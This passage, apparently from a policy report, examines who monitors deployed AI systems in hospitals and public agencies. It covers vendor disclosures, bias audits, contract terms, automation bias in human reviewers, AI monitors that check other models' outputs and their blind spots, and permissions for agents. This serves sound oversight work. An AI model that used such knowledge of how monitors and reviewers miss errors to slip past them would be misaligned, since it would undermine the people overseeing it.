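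UW Health had unusual advantages. Its university supplied biostatisticians and clinical trial specialists, and Abridge staff co-wrote the report. UW Health also had a financial reason to look for this fault. Hospitals' income depends on accurate codes, so it already employed coders with the skill to catch it. Hospitals may not have a team of professionals looking for faults that harm patients without affecting revenue.

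### Whose job is monitoring?

Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025), in *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, interviewed 21 experts, including clinicians, computer scientists, lawyers and specialists in clinical information systems. Almost all knew that models deteriorate, and most could describe a failure, but they had usually discovered these failures by chance. A computer scientist recalled a hospital laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months before a researcher noticed that the data made no sense. The interview does not make clear whether that system used AI, but a hospital could miss a deteriorating model in the same way.

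The "responsibility vacuum" of the title is that nobody regards monitoring as their job. One machine-learning researcher doubted that researchers should have to make sure a deployment goes well. Interviewees said hospital IT departments were too busy keeping old software running to monitor AI. A legal expert compared relying on the doctor to catch every error with sending a whole football team off the pitch "except the goalie". Clinicians, like the agency's caseworkers, each see too few cases to notice a pattern. One nurse may see a tool fail for a patient from a small group this month, and another may see the same failure next year, without either knowing about the other's case.

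This can be true even though the national survey seems to contradict it. In 2024, 74% of hospitals said that several people or bodies were accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and only 3% chose "none of the above". A special committee was the most common answer, at 66%, and IT staff were the least common of the people or bodies listed, at 41%. But a committee can be accountable for evaluation without having anyone to do the analysis, and if several bodies share the task, each can assume that another is doing it. The benefits agency could easily make the same mistake by appointing an AI board but no analyst.

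Staff turnover makes the gap worse. One interviewee's academic hospital hired junior engineers because it could not afford senior ones, trained them, and then lost them to better-paid jobs. When they leave, the hospital loses much of what it knows about its own models. An organisation that relies on one analyst may therefore fall from a high capability level to a low one in a month.

Owens and colleagues go further and argue that the ignorance is partly strategic, since a hospital may escape liability for harm it never knew about. Their interviews support part of this. Participants said that colleagues knew about bias and drift but pressed ahead for fear of being "left behind". That is evidence that hospitals put speed first, but not that they avoid knowledge to escape blame, which few managers would admit in an interview. The researchers also recruited only a small sample, through personal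 contacts, academic websites and recommendations. All the participants did some academic research, so ordinary community hospitals hardly feature.

Interviews with radiologists suggest a similar lack of routine, even in the specialty with the most approved AI products. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States. The interviewees most often monitored a tool by manually comparing its results on old cases with the radiologist's report. Most of the projects they described had not yet gone fully live, which may partly explain why they improvised. Limited time and resources were among their main difficulties. Chow and colleagues also cite a 2022 survey in which 58% of 185 respondents did not compare the AI's accuracy with the radiologist's diagnosis.

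One person interviewed by Owens and colleagues suggested borrowing a rule from hospital laboratories. In the United States, a laboratory has to check a test locally even if the national regulator has approved it. A named director answers for the result, so it is clear who is responsible even when the director delegates the work.

### What monitoring costs

Nobody has produced a figure for the cost of monitoring that another hospital could use in its budget. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment*, reviewed 15 reports on 12 uses of AI in hospital administration and documentation, including UW Health's. They also cite a review of 117 economic evaluations of AI, of which 57% reported operating costs and 28% reported the cost of setting up the system.

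A hospital's testing can be measured by the work staff do, the value of their time, or the money the hospital spends. UW Health's 598 hours measure the work. At an assumed $50 an hour for a coder's time, those hours were worth about $30,000. But the hospital's spending would have risen by that amount only if it had hired extra coders or paid overtime. If its existing coders did the review instead of other work, the hospital went without that other work. Most of the studies describe the work without putting a value on it or reporting any spending.

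At another American hospital system, UCI Health, researchers counted 1,804 edits by clinicians to AI-drafted notes from 200 visits, about nine per visit. They did not measure how long the edits took. In Taiwan, three hospitals that used a language model for nurses' handover notes reported operating costs of $1,871 to $2,464 a month and an estimated saving of 474 to 981 hours of nurses' time. The nurses still had to check and correct every note. The hospitals did not report monitoring costs separately. The hours saved would reduce spending only if the hospitals cut overtime or staff, or used the time for other work they would have had to pay for.

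Extra checking does not always mean more work overall. In a German eye clinic, senior doctors continued to review notes after the clinic introduced an AI tool. The researchers found no significant increase in revisions compared with doctors who did not use the tool, and those who used it wrote their notes more efficiently.

Some of the cost comes at the end of a system's life. A government hospital in Southeast Asia launched a chatbot for its staff in December 2023 and shut it down in February 2025 after a review of costs and benefits. Few people used it, and other systems did some of the same things. Departments had to keep its content up to date on top of their normal work, and the hospital paid for licences, secure hosting and support. To decide on the shutdown, someone had to know how many people used the chatbot and what it cost to run. The hospital did not record what the shutdown cost.

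## Can vendor disclosures, outside auditors or shared teams replace in-house staff?

UW Health had biostatisticians and professional coders to call on, but most deployers employ nobody like that. A town council that buys the same claims-sorting system as the benefits agency may have a single IT officer. There is a good argument for leaving testing to the vendor, which knows how the product works and can learn from many customers. Suppose a fault sends one claim in every 1,000 to the wrong queue. A council with 200 claims a week would see the fault about once every five weeks and would probably treat each case as a one-off. Across 100 such councils, the vendor would have 20 cases a week to learn from. It could also fix the fault for all of them at once, just as Anthropic's reversal of its changes to Claude Code reached every customer. If each council hired its own tester, the public would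 be paying 100 people to look for the same fault.

This argument works only if the vendor can recognise those 20 cases. The vendor may hold the applications and the scores, but it doesn't know which claimants were honest unless the councils tell it. Some faults also come from the customer's own set-up, like the missing list of diagnoses at UW Health, and the vendor can't find those by testing only its own model. The councils would also depend on the vendor to share what it knows.

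### What vendors disclose

The GovAI Coalition, a network of public bodies that San José, California, started in 2023, publishes a form called the AI FactSheet. The form has 23 open-ended questions for vendors on topics such as the system's purpose, training data and performance. Hundreds of vendors and more than 300 public bodies have used it. For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues analysed 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people, nine at vendors and ten in public bodies.

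Two of the researchers scored the answers separately, then settled their disagreements by discussion. They used a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, on which 1 means little or no relevant information, 2 partial disclosure and 3 substantive disclosure. One vendor that scored 1 for training data wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Another scored 2 for stating that its tool was trained on towns' old planning files, though it didn't name the towns.

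Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 getting the top score of 3. On training data, seven scored 3, ten scored 2 and 22 scored 1. On performance, 21 reported no results, although 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy. Vendors that gave numbers often didn't explain how they got them, as in "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". None had tested its system on a public dataset, so a buyer could not compare two products. One vendor reported that its tool cut report-writing time by 70 to 90 percent, which is useful to a buyer but does not show whether the reports were correct.

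The interviews help explain these gaps. The coalition publishes completed FactSheets in a searchable registry, so vendors treat them partly as advertising, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its own. Vendors also feared that competitors would use public-records laws to obtain whatever they sent to a government. One said it would never list its methods because "that's our edge". Other vendors had built their products on another company's model, such as GPT-4, and did not know what data its developer had used, so stronger incentives to disclose would not help.

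Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that buyers should not judge a system by its FactSheet, but they still think the form is useful for starting a conversation. One vendor wrote that it managed bias through a "mandatory human review process". That is almost worthless as evidence, but the buyer can follow up by asking who does the reviewing, how many cases they see and what they have found. One official described a vendor that gave imperfect answers in good faith because it trusted the agency not to use them against it. Using the form to start a conversation seems sensible, though the researchers give only examples and do not report how often a follow-up question got a better answer. It also leaves much of the work to the buyer, who has to notice what is missing and understand the reply.

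These vendors all chose to join the coalition's scheme, so others may disclose even less. But the same vendors might tell a customer more under a confidentiality agreement than they would on a public form, especially if the customer is a private company not subject to public-records laws.

### When cities asked for more

Some buyers have asked vendors for information and been refused. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 19 employees of seven American cities, held between December 2023 and June 2024. Five of the seven cities had no capacity to build AI themselves. Employees reported that vendors refused to break down accuracy by demographic group, to say whether they would train models on the city's data, or to let the city switch off new AI features. Vendors often cited intellectual property.

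A city can refuse to buy from a vendor that withholds information. One IT director, whom the researchers call Rebecca, turned down a vendor that called basic information about its model's performance "proprietary". She could do so because her city required an AI review for any purchase. Reviewers elsewhere could only advise, like the specialists at Phoenix, and many purchases went ahead although the vendor had not met the city's standards.

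Cities also struggled with the answers they did get. A privacy specialist's department asked vendors for their R-squared value, which measures how much of the variation in an outcome a model accounts for, but did not know what value would be good enough. The theory of absorptive capacity predicts this difficulty. In another city, the staff who bought a chatbot never discussed the risk of false answers with the vendor. Johnson and colleagues found that vendors did not provide such basic information unless asked.

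Vendors often supplied no evaluation of a system's performance after the sale. Staff in one city that had bought a gunshot detection system had to invent their own measures of whether it worked. Some employees welcomed this work, partly because they expected vendors to report selectively, but several others thought monitoring was the vendor's responsibility. If the vendor does not do it either, the city is in the same position as the hospitals where nobody regarded monitoring as their job.

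The researchers recruited interviewees through personal contacts and introductions, and large cities are over-represented. Smaller places probably have less expertise. Three people worked on both this study and the FactSheet study, so the two are not fully independent. But the studies used different evidence, and the completed forms support what the city employees said.

### Auditors and certificates

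An outside auditor can employ the statisticians that a council can't, and has no product to sell. New York City has tried using outside auditors on a large scale. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent "bias audit" every year and publish a summary. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours tracking down these summaries for *Auditing the Audits*, and found 116 audits in 44 reports.

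Each audit must report an *impact ratio*, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. As a rule of thumb, American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination. The New York law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a much lower ratio and still comply.

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), an early study of the law, collected 386 published ratios, and Gerchick and colleagues report that 96% of them were above the 0.8 rule of thumb. But many applicants do not state their race or sex, and the audits leave them out of the ratios. Suppose 50 of 100 known men and 42 of 100 known women advance, a ratio of 0.84. Another 50 applicants left the question blank, and ten of them advanced. If all 50 were women, the true rate for women would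 be 52 out of 150, and the ratio would fall to 0.69. An auditor without the missing data cannot rule out that ratio or a lower one. When Gerchick and colleagues allowed for missing applicants, they found that the tools could often fall below 0.8.

Auditors can examine only what they receive. The people who did these audits told other researchers that they had trouble getting the data they needed, and some audits used "test data" instead of records from the tool's real use. The audits required by law also cover only race and sex, so a tool that rejects older or disabled applicants can pass. Audits can still be useful, because a deployer that commissions its own can ask for more than the law does. An auditor with Michigan Medicine's records could have run the same test of Epic's sepsis model if someone at the hospital had chosen the definition of sepsis.

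The party that commissions an audit also influences it. If the vendor pays, the auditor's next contract depends on the company it is judging. Gerchick and colleagues cite warnings that auditors may choose data or models that give a flattering result, though these are not proven cases. Phoenix is an actual case. Its own executives shaped a review that wrongly passed the system, while Gartner, working for another department, gave the correct warning. An agency that buys an audit would therefore do well to have someone outside the project commission it and receive the report.

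Audits also go out of date. New York's are valid for a year, but a model alias such as DeepSeek's can move through several releases in that time. A certificate for a product that used the alias would then cover models the auditor had never examined. An audit remains useful only if the audit report names the version tested and the deployer knows which version it is running.

A deployer can't assume that the authorities have checked an audit's quality, either. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's inspectors had mishandled complaints and made mistakes in their reviews of employers' compliance. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*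 notes that the city has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

Several of the city employees whom Johnson and colleagues interviewed wanted a certificate that would spare them from having to judge an AI system themselves. Public bodies already rely on certificates for information security, such as SOC 2 and the ISO standards, but Kuehnert and colleagues point out that nothing comparable exists for a model's behaviour, its bias or its fit with a particular setting. A good certificate could save buyers some work, for example by confirming that a sepsis model ranks patients well, but each hospital would still have to decide where to set its own alert threshold.

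### Terms to put in the contract

Many of the cities that were refused answers had no contractual right to them. Kim and Kesari (2026), in *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. Legal boilerplate made up 77% of them. Only 5.3% dealt with transparency, including rights to audit the system, and 2.4% with fairness and accountability. The transparency provisions number about 200, slightly less than one per contract, and some contracts presumably had none. In a separate set of more than 600 state contracts, the average length was seven years, so a buyer that forgets a clause may wait years for another chance to include it.

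Lawyers and procurement specialists have drafted terms that would help. Draft rules from the US General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, count the system's logs as the government's own data (GSA's *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions*). The law firm Morgan Lewis' *Contracts for AI Agent Development and Implementation* (2025) describes clauses that oblige the vendor to give notice of material changes and to update or retrain a faulty model by a deadline. Among the warning signs in Open Contracting Partnership's *Best practices in AI procurement* (2026) are a long term with no way out, the absence of performance benchmarks, and training that the vendor provides once, with nothing for staff who join later. Every one of these terms needs somebody to use it:

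| Term | What it allows the benefits agency to do | Who has to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | See what the system received and did in a disputed claim | An analyst who can follow one claim through the record |
| Test access | Run old claims through the system whenever it likes | Caseworkers who know the right answers, and an analyst to compare results |
| Notice of changes | Test a new version before claimants meet it | Someone who reads the notices and can tell which ones matter |
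| Repair deadline | Make the vendor fix a fault within a set time | Staff who can demonstrate the fault with examples |
| Approval of the vendor's suppliers | Object if the vendor moves to another developer's model | A contract manager with technical advice |
| Exit | Take its data and leave without a penalty | Staff who can do the work another way in the meantime |
| Repeat training | Train new staff when others leave | A manager who gives them the time |

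A contract can also assign responsibility for information that nobody in the deal has. An article in the National Law Review argues that a vendor should answer for its suppliers because it is best placed to check them. The vendor is certainly better placed than the agency, but the vendors in the FactSheet study often knew little about the models inside their own products, and a contract clause would not have changed that. The clause would determine who pays for a failure and so give the vendor a reason to choose its supplier carefully, but it would not help the agency spot the failure.

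Contract clauses can also be overrated. Kim and Kesari report that Michigan's contract for MiDAS had no meaningful terms on transparency, bias testing or independent audits, and neither did the ten-year contract for its replacement, which is expected to cost about $78 million. They argue that such terms could have exposed the false fraud findings earlier. That may be right, but Michigan could have checked a sample of its own findings without them. Open Contracting Partnership warns in *Contract clauses* that even the strictest contract is no failsafe, and that unrealistic demands can cause negotiations to collapse.

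Some purchases involve no negotiation. Johnson and colleagues found that cities acquired most of their AI outside the formal tender process, for example as free software, as a donation or on a purchasing card. A council employee who pays a small monthly subscription usually accepts the vendor's standard terms, and the IT department may not know the tool exists. Even with a formal contract, one city that was struggling to reach its vendor discovered that it was entitled to only five support phone calls.

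### Shared teams

Deployers can also help one another. San José started the GovAI Coalition after vendors hesitated to answer its questions about privacy and data, and staff in other cities reported the same experience (GovAI Coalition's *Government AI Coalition*). About 50 agencies joined the first call in November 2023. By April 2026 the coalition had more than 3,000 members in over 900 agencies, and San José's council voted to make it an independent non-profit, partly because it was hard to raise money for a city project (Government Technology's *San Jose City Council Makes GovAI Coalition a Nonprofit*).

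Members of the GovAI Coalition share policy templates, descriptions of how they use AI, a model vendor agreement and contracts that other agencies can join. This saves a small council from working out which questions to ask. But the coalition's starter guide assigns each shared tool to somebody on the member's own staff. The governance handbook goes to the agency's "AI expert(s)", the FactSheet that vendors fill in and a guide to measuring performance go to its buyers and lawyers, and the incident plan goes to its cybersecurity team. A council with one IT officer would have to give that person most of these roles. The coalition reviews FactSheets mainly to check that they are complete, so each member has to judge the quality of the answers itself.

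Kuehnert and colleagues suggest that the coalition could help governments share their experiences as buyers. That would give the councils some of the vendor's advantage. If 100 councils reported every misrouted claim to a common list, the fault that each sees once every five weeks would appear 20 times a week. The list would still depend on each council checking its own claims, because councils can report only the cases they notice.

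Sharing can also spread mistakes. Kim and Kesari found that states made more than four in five of the AI contracts in the larger set through a single joint purchasing scheme, in which one state negotiates and the others adopt the result. If the lead state forgets to ask for notice of model changes, dozens of governments go without it. Cities that join another government's contract often do not renegotiate its terms.

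Hospitals in one system can share more than members of a coalition can, because the system may employ analysts with access to all its hospitals' records. That may be one reason they are more likely than independent hospitals to have tested their models, although systems also tend to have more money. The four health systems that tested Epic's second sepsis model shared one method, so none had to design its own study, but each had to use its own patients' records to work out where to set the alert threshold. A central analyst could do that calculation for a small hospital, but someone on its wards would still have to say how many alerts the nurses can handle.

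Central government teams tend to offer advice and training. The State of Georgia's innovation lab holds ChatGPT courses and office hours, helps agencies with their AI policies and runs pilots, including one on translation. The D.C. government's *AI Procurement Handbook* has a chapter on monitoring AI after purchase. The Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics' *AI Vendor Assessment Plan* includes a form for rating a vendor's description of its model as adequate, having minor gaps or insufficient. Choosing a rating requires someone who knows what a good description contains.

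San José uses its central staff more selectively. Its Digital Privacy Office reviews each department's request to buy AI and approves the low-risk ones quickly. For high-risk systems, it carries out an impact assessment and requires a FactSheet, followed by testing and monitoring. The office has no budget line of its own, which makes the model cheap to copy, but its staff have to fit the work around their other duties.

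Many central teams are too weak to do even this much. StateScoop's *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (2026) reports a survey by the association of state chief information officers, which found that many AI leadership posts lack sufficient staff, money or authority. British MPs worried that their government's planned centre of excellence would have the same problem.

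A central team also has less direct knowledge of how individual offices work. In November 2025 Canada published a register of 409 AI systems in 42 federal institutions. In *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), Das, Tessono and colleagues analysed every entry and found that the register describes the technology but obscures the judgement and training staff need to run it, and how they handle uncertain results. An official who knew the benefits agency's system only from such an entry could not tell whether caseworkers ever overrule it.

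### What can go outside

An agency can safely buy or share work that would come out the same for any deployer, such as a test method or a contract clause, and specialist work that it needs only occasionally. It has to keep the work that depends on its own cases or on its authority to act. Most steps of the oversight loop contain some of each:

| Task | What others can supply | What the agency's own staff have to do |
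|---|---|---|
| Buying | Standard questions and clauses; other buyers' experience | Define a correct decision; refuse a bad product |
| Testing before launch | The method, a statistician, a security test | Provide cases with known answers; decide which errors matter most |
| Detecting faults | Warnings of faults found elsewhere; a yearly audit | Re-sort samples of claims; know when rules or claimants have changed |
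| Diagnosing | The vendor's engineers, who can see inside the product | Show the fault with examples; rule out the agency's own forms and settings |
| Deciding | Advice | Choose whether to stop the system, and answer for the choice |
| Correcting | Repairs to the model or product | Move the cut-off or sort claims by hand until the repair arrives |
| Checking the fix | A repeat of the standard tests | Confirm it on the agency's own claims |

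Checking fixes is the task an agency would most naturally leave to the vendor, but it is also the one the agency has the most reason to do itself. The vendor has just announced that the problem is solved, so it is unlikely to look for evidence that it isn't. The agency can check the fix by reusing the claims that revealed the fault.

Ten councils could reasonably share one analyst, who would design the samples and interpret the results while a caseworker in each council sorted the claims. This would work well in ordinary weeks, but the councils all use the same product, so a bad update would hit all ten on the same day. If the analyst needed two days for each, the last council would wait four working weeks. It would need someone on its own staff who could tell that the system had gone wrong and had the authority to switch it off until the analyst arrived.

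## Can front-line reviewers or AI monitoring tools do the checking?

A council that might wait four weeks for a shared analyst will look for protection that needs no analyst. It could have a caseworker approve each output before it takes effect, or buy software that monitors the system and raises alerts. American policymakers increasingly favour human review, which Spatola (2026) describes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* as the emerging default safeguard for AI in government. Caseworkers also know the benefit rules and are already on the payroll, so they look like the cheap option.

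### Why reviewers miss errors

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. People may act on wrong advice, or overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. At the benefits agency, a caseworker might send an honest claimant to the investigators because the score is high, or pay a fraudulent claim without reading it properly because the score is low.

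Knowing the work well seems to help. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Atman, Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 trainee radiologists written reports on 15 invented breast scans, each with an AI's estimate of the cancer risk. The estimate agreed with expert opinion in about half the cases each trainee saw and was deliberately wrong in the rest. The trainees then chose what to do next, such as ordering a biopsy. In an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

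| Reviewers | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Junior residents (Atman) | 77% | 45% |
| Senior residents (Atman) | 91% | 89% |
| Inexperienced radiologists (Dratsch) | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists (Dratsch) | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced radiologists (Dratsch) | 82% | 46% |

The senior residents' accuracy barely fell, from 91% to 89%, a difference of one answer in 75. The very experienced radiologists did much worse, perhaps because they had learned to trust the AI from its first ten suggestions. The wrong estimates in Atman's study were also typically off by about 41 percentage points, which an experienced reader could easily notice. There were only ten senior residents, and Atman and colleagues doubt that training level alone is a sufficient safeguard.

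General training in AI does not guarantee that reviewers will catch its errors either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to judge their output. In summer 2025, each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions. For half of the physicians, the suggestions contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. This group scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether they would have done worse without it.

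Reviewers can also be too sceptical. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people to judge whether a tutor had praised a student well, with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. When the AI gave a wrong verdict without an explanation, the tutors erred 66% of the time and the lay people 76%. When its verdict was correct, the tutors erred 21% of the time and the lay people 13%. The lay people scored slightly higher overall (75% against 71%), but both groups would have done better by always following the AI. Without the AI, the tutors did no better than the lay people, so their scepticism may have come more from confidence than from skill. When the AI explained its verdict in writing, both groups followed it more, including when it was wrong.

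Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Each person identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, saw advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. On the easier pictures, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. The cadets knew more about AI and did better in practice rounds, but a clear gap remained after the researchers adjusted for both. The gap may reflect military training, although the researchers can't prove that, and the public took the test three years before the cadets did.

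The design of the reviewer's job also affects how many errors reviewers correct. In the experiment in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 participants checked an AI's labels. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they corrected fewer wrong labels when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. If the agency's caseworkers can approve a score with one click but have to write a paragraph to overrule it, they will probably overrule too few scores.

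People may be more careful in their own jobs than in a laboratory. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work, and the studies that did detect bias under those conditions found much weaker evidence of it. However, AI errors are rarer in real work, which can make automation bias worse. In several of these experiments, a fifth to a half of the AI's advice was wrong, whereas the agency's caseworkers might see fifty correct scores for each wrong one. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

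### Green's argument and the replies

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that rely on people to oversee governments' algorithms. Green argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies create a false sense of security. This makes it easier to adopt flawed systems and lets agencies and vendors blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. Michigan's fraud system fits this argument, since 44% of the findings that staff had played a part in were still wrong.

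Green would instead require an agency, before it adopts an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of human review works. The public would then have a chance to examine and approve the agency's case.

A later experiment supports Green's doubts about reviewers. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair AI or a biased one. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether the AI was fair or biased. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

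Defenders of human oversight reply that it can work under the right conditions. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four: reviewers need the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, enough self-control to do the job properly, and intentions that suit the role. Even a conscientious caseworker fails the second condition if they have two minutes per claim and can't see the applicant's documents.

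In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) accept that oversight fails easily and can create an illusion of control. They would divide the work into layers. A real-time reviewer corrects individual outputs, someone else watches aggregate results and can have the system redesigned or retrained, and a compliance officer enforces laws and contracts. They want organisations to assign these roles explicitly and train people for them.

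Green could accept most of this, because both replies describe what good oversight would require and neither shows that organisations usually provide it. The remaining disagreement is about what to assume when nobody has tested the reviewers. Simply requiring a human reviewer means assuming that the review works, whereas Green would make the agency prove it.

Testing reviewers is possible but takes some technical skill. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for checking AI agents in drug development, treats human review as another control whose timing and effectiveness need direct evaluation. The agency could mix claims with known wrong scores into the normal queue and count how many of those scores its caseworkers overrule. It would need a fair number of these claims because, as *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out, a single decision rarely shows bias. Time stamps can also help, since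 an approval after four seconds suggests that the caseworker didn't read the claim. The agency would also have to repeat the test, because reviewers' behaviour can change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a study of judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but later drifted back to their earlier habits.

If the caseworkers do badly, the agency can have them sort each claim before they see the score. Asking people to decide first reduces over-reliance, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). But it also uses up most of the time the system was meant to save.

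### The case for AI that monitors AI

Reading every output takes more people than many organisations have. Rudolf Rojas, who manages IT programmes and security at the US Agriculture Department, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" after cuts to staff and contractors. He wants AI tools to do the work and report back to people, with continuous monitoring of the tools and networks (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). An adviser at US Customs and Border Protection spoke in favour of humans in the loop at the same event.

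An AI monitor is typically a second language model that reads the first system's inputs and outputs and flags those that look wrong. It can read all of them within minutes, and it applies the same written criteria at any hour, even after a long run of correct answers. It can also be fairly accurate. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports that a language model's grades for AI answers to surgical patients' questions came close to physicians' grades, though it does not claim that the two are equivalent.

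A monitor can also make human reviewers better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, three of them deliberately wrong. Half the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each suggestion, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The benefit could well be smaller in ordinary use, where far fewer than half the suggestions are wrong.

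Rojas would let agents run without a person only if they had minimal privileges, and only in an organisation with a good risk management framework, a thorough analysis of its networks and a well-isolated zone within them. Meeting those conditions takes skilled staff, so the department would still need its engineers, although it would need fewer people to approve outputs.

### What a monitor leaves for people to do

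Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs a day, of which 1% are bad. A monitor catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good outputs | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

At five minutes each, reviewing every output would take about 833 hours a day, or 111 people working 7.5-hour days. Reviewing only the 585 flagged outputs takes about 49 hours, or six to seven people. The monitor cuts the work by 94%, but an organisation that bought it to avoid hiring reviewers still needs a small team.

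More than five in six flags are false alarms, even though the monitor is right about 95% of good outputs, because good outputs far outnumber bad ones. The reviewers will therefore get used to dismissing flags. *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often lead people to stop using automation altogether. If the reviewers wrongly dismiss one in five of the real problems the monitor flags, another 18 bad outputs get through, raising the total missed from 10 to 28.

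Someone first has to specify what the monitor should look for. If its instructions cover only rude or incoherent letters, it may pass a polite letter that misstates the claimant's entitlement. An experienced caseworker is the obvious person to define a bad output, perhaps with an analyst to turn the definition into instructions and test them.

Someone also has to choose how sensitive the monitor should be. On a less sensitive setting, it might catch 80% of the bad outputs and wrongly flag 2% of the good ones, leaving the team with 278 flags a day and about 23 hours of work. That saves nearly 26 hours a day but lets ten more bad outputs through, so the agency saves about two and a half hours of work for each extra error it accepts. The vendor can't judge for the agency whether that is acceptable, because it is worthwhile if the errors are clumsy sentences but terrible if each one stops a family's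 benefits for a month.

The team then has to measure the monitor's errors. Staff can count false alarms by reviewing flagged outputs, but that won't uncover the ten bad outputs the monitor missed. A random sample of 500 unflagged outputs would contain, on average, only about 0.5 of these. Testing the monitor on 200 old outputs that staff already know are bad takes less work. It should catch about 180, give or take four by chance, so a result of 160 would mean it had got worse. But the next fault may not resemble the old cases, so staff still have to read some unflagged outputs and add any new kind of error to the test set.

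A monitor may make the same mistakes as the system it checks. If the vendor built both on the same model, both may flag gaps in a fruit picker's earnings as suspicious. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* lists shared errors among the risks, along with models' tendency to favour their own output. The agency can reduce the risk by choosing a monitor from a different developer, as Qazi and colleagues did when they drew ratings from three families of models. But it must first know which model each product uses, and the vendors in the FactSheet study often disclosed very little.

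Finally, people have to interpret the alerts and act on them. Suppose the number of flags rises from 585 to 670 a day. The system may be producing twice as many bad outputs, which would give 180 real problems and 490 false alarms. Or the monitor may be flagging slightly more good outputs after an update, which would give the same 90 real problems as before and 580 false alarms. To find out which happened, the agency has to check whether about 27% or about 13% of the flags are real. If the system is producing more bad outputs, the agency may need to stop it, and someone with the authority to do so must be on duty when the alert arrives.

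### What agents add

Most of this assumes that a person can review an output before it does harm. An AI agent sends the letter or changes the record itself, so the agency has to control what the agent can do as well as check its actions afterwards.

Permissions are the main control. An agent that handles changes of address needs to read one claimant's record and change one field in it, but doesn't need access to the records of anyone else in the household. To set such limits, the agency needs a caseworker who knows what the task involves and an engineer who knows what the software allows. Researchers seem to have studied permissions less than how well agents reason. Of the sources reviewed for *VITAL*, 85% dealt with reasoning and planning, but only 46% dealt with tool use, including whether an agent's actions were authorised.

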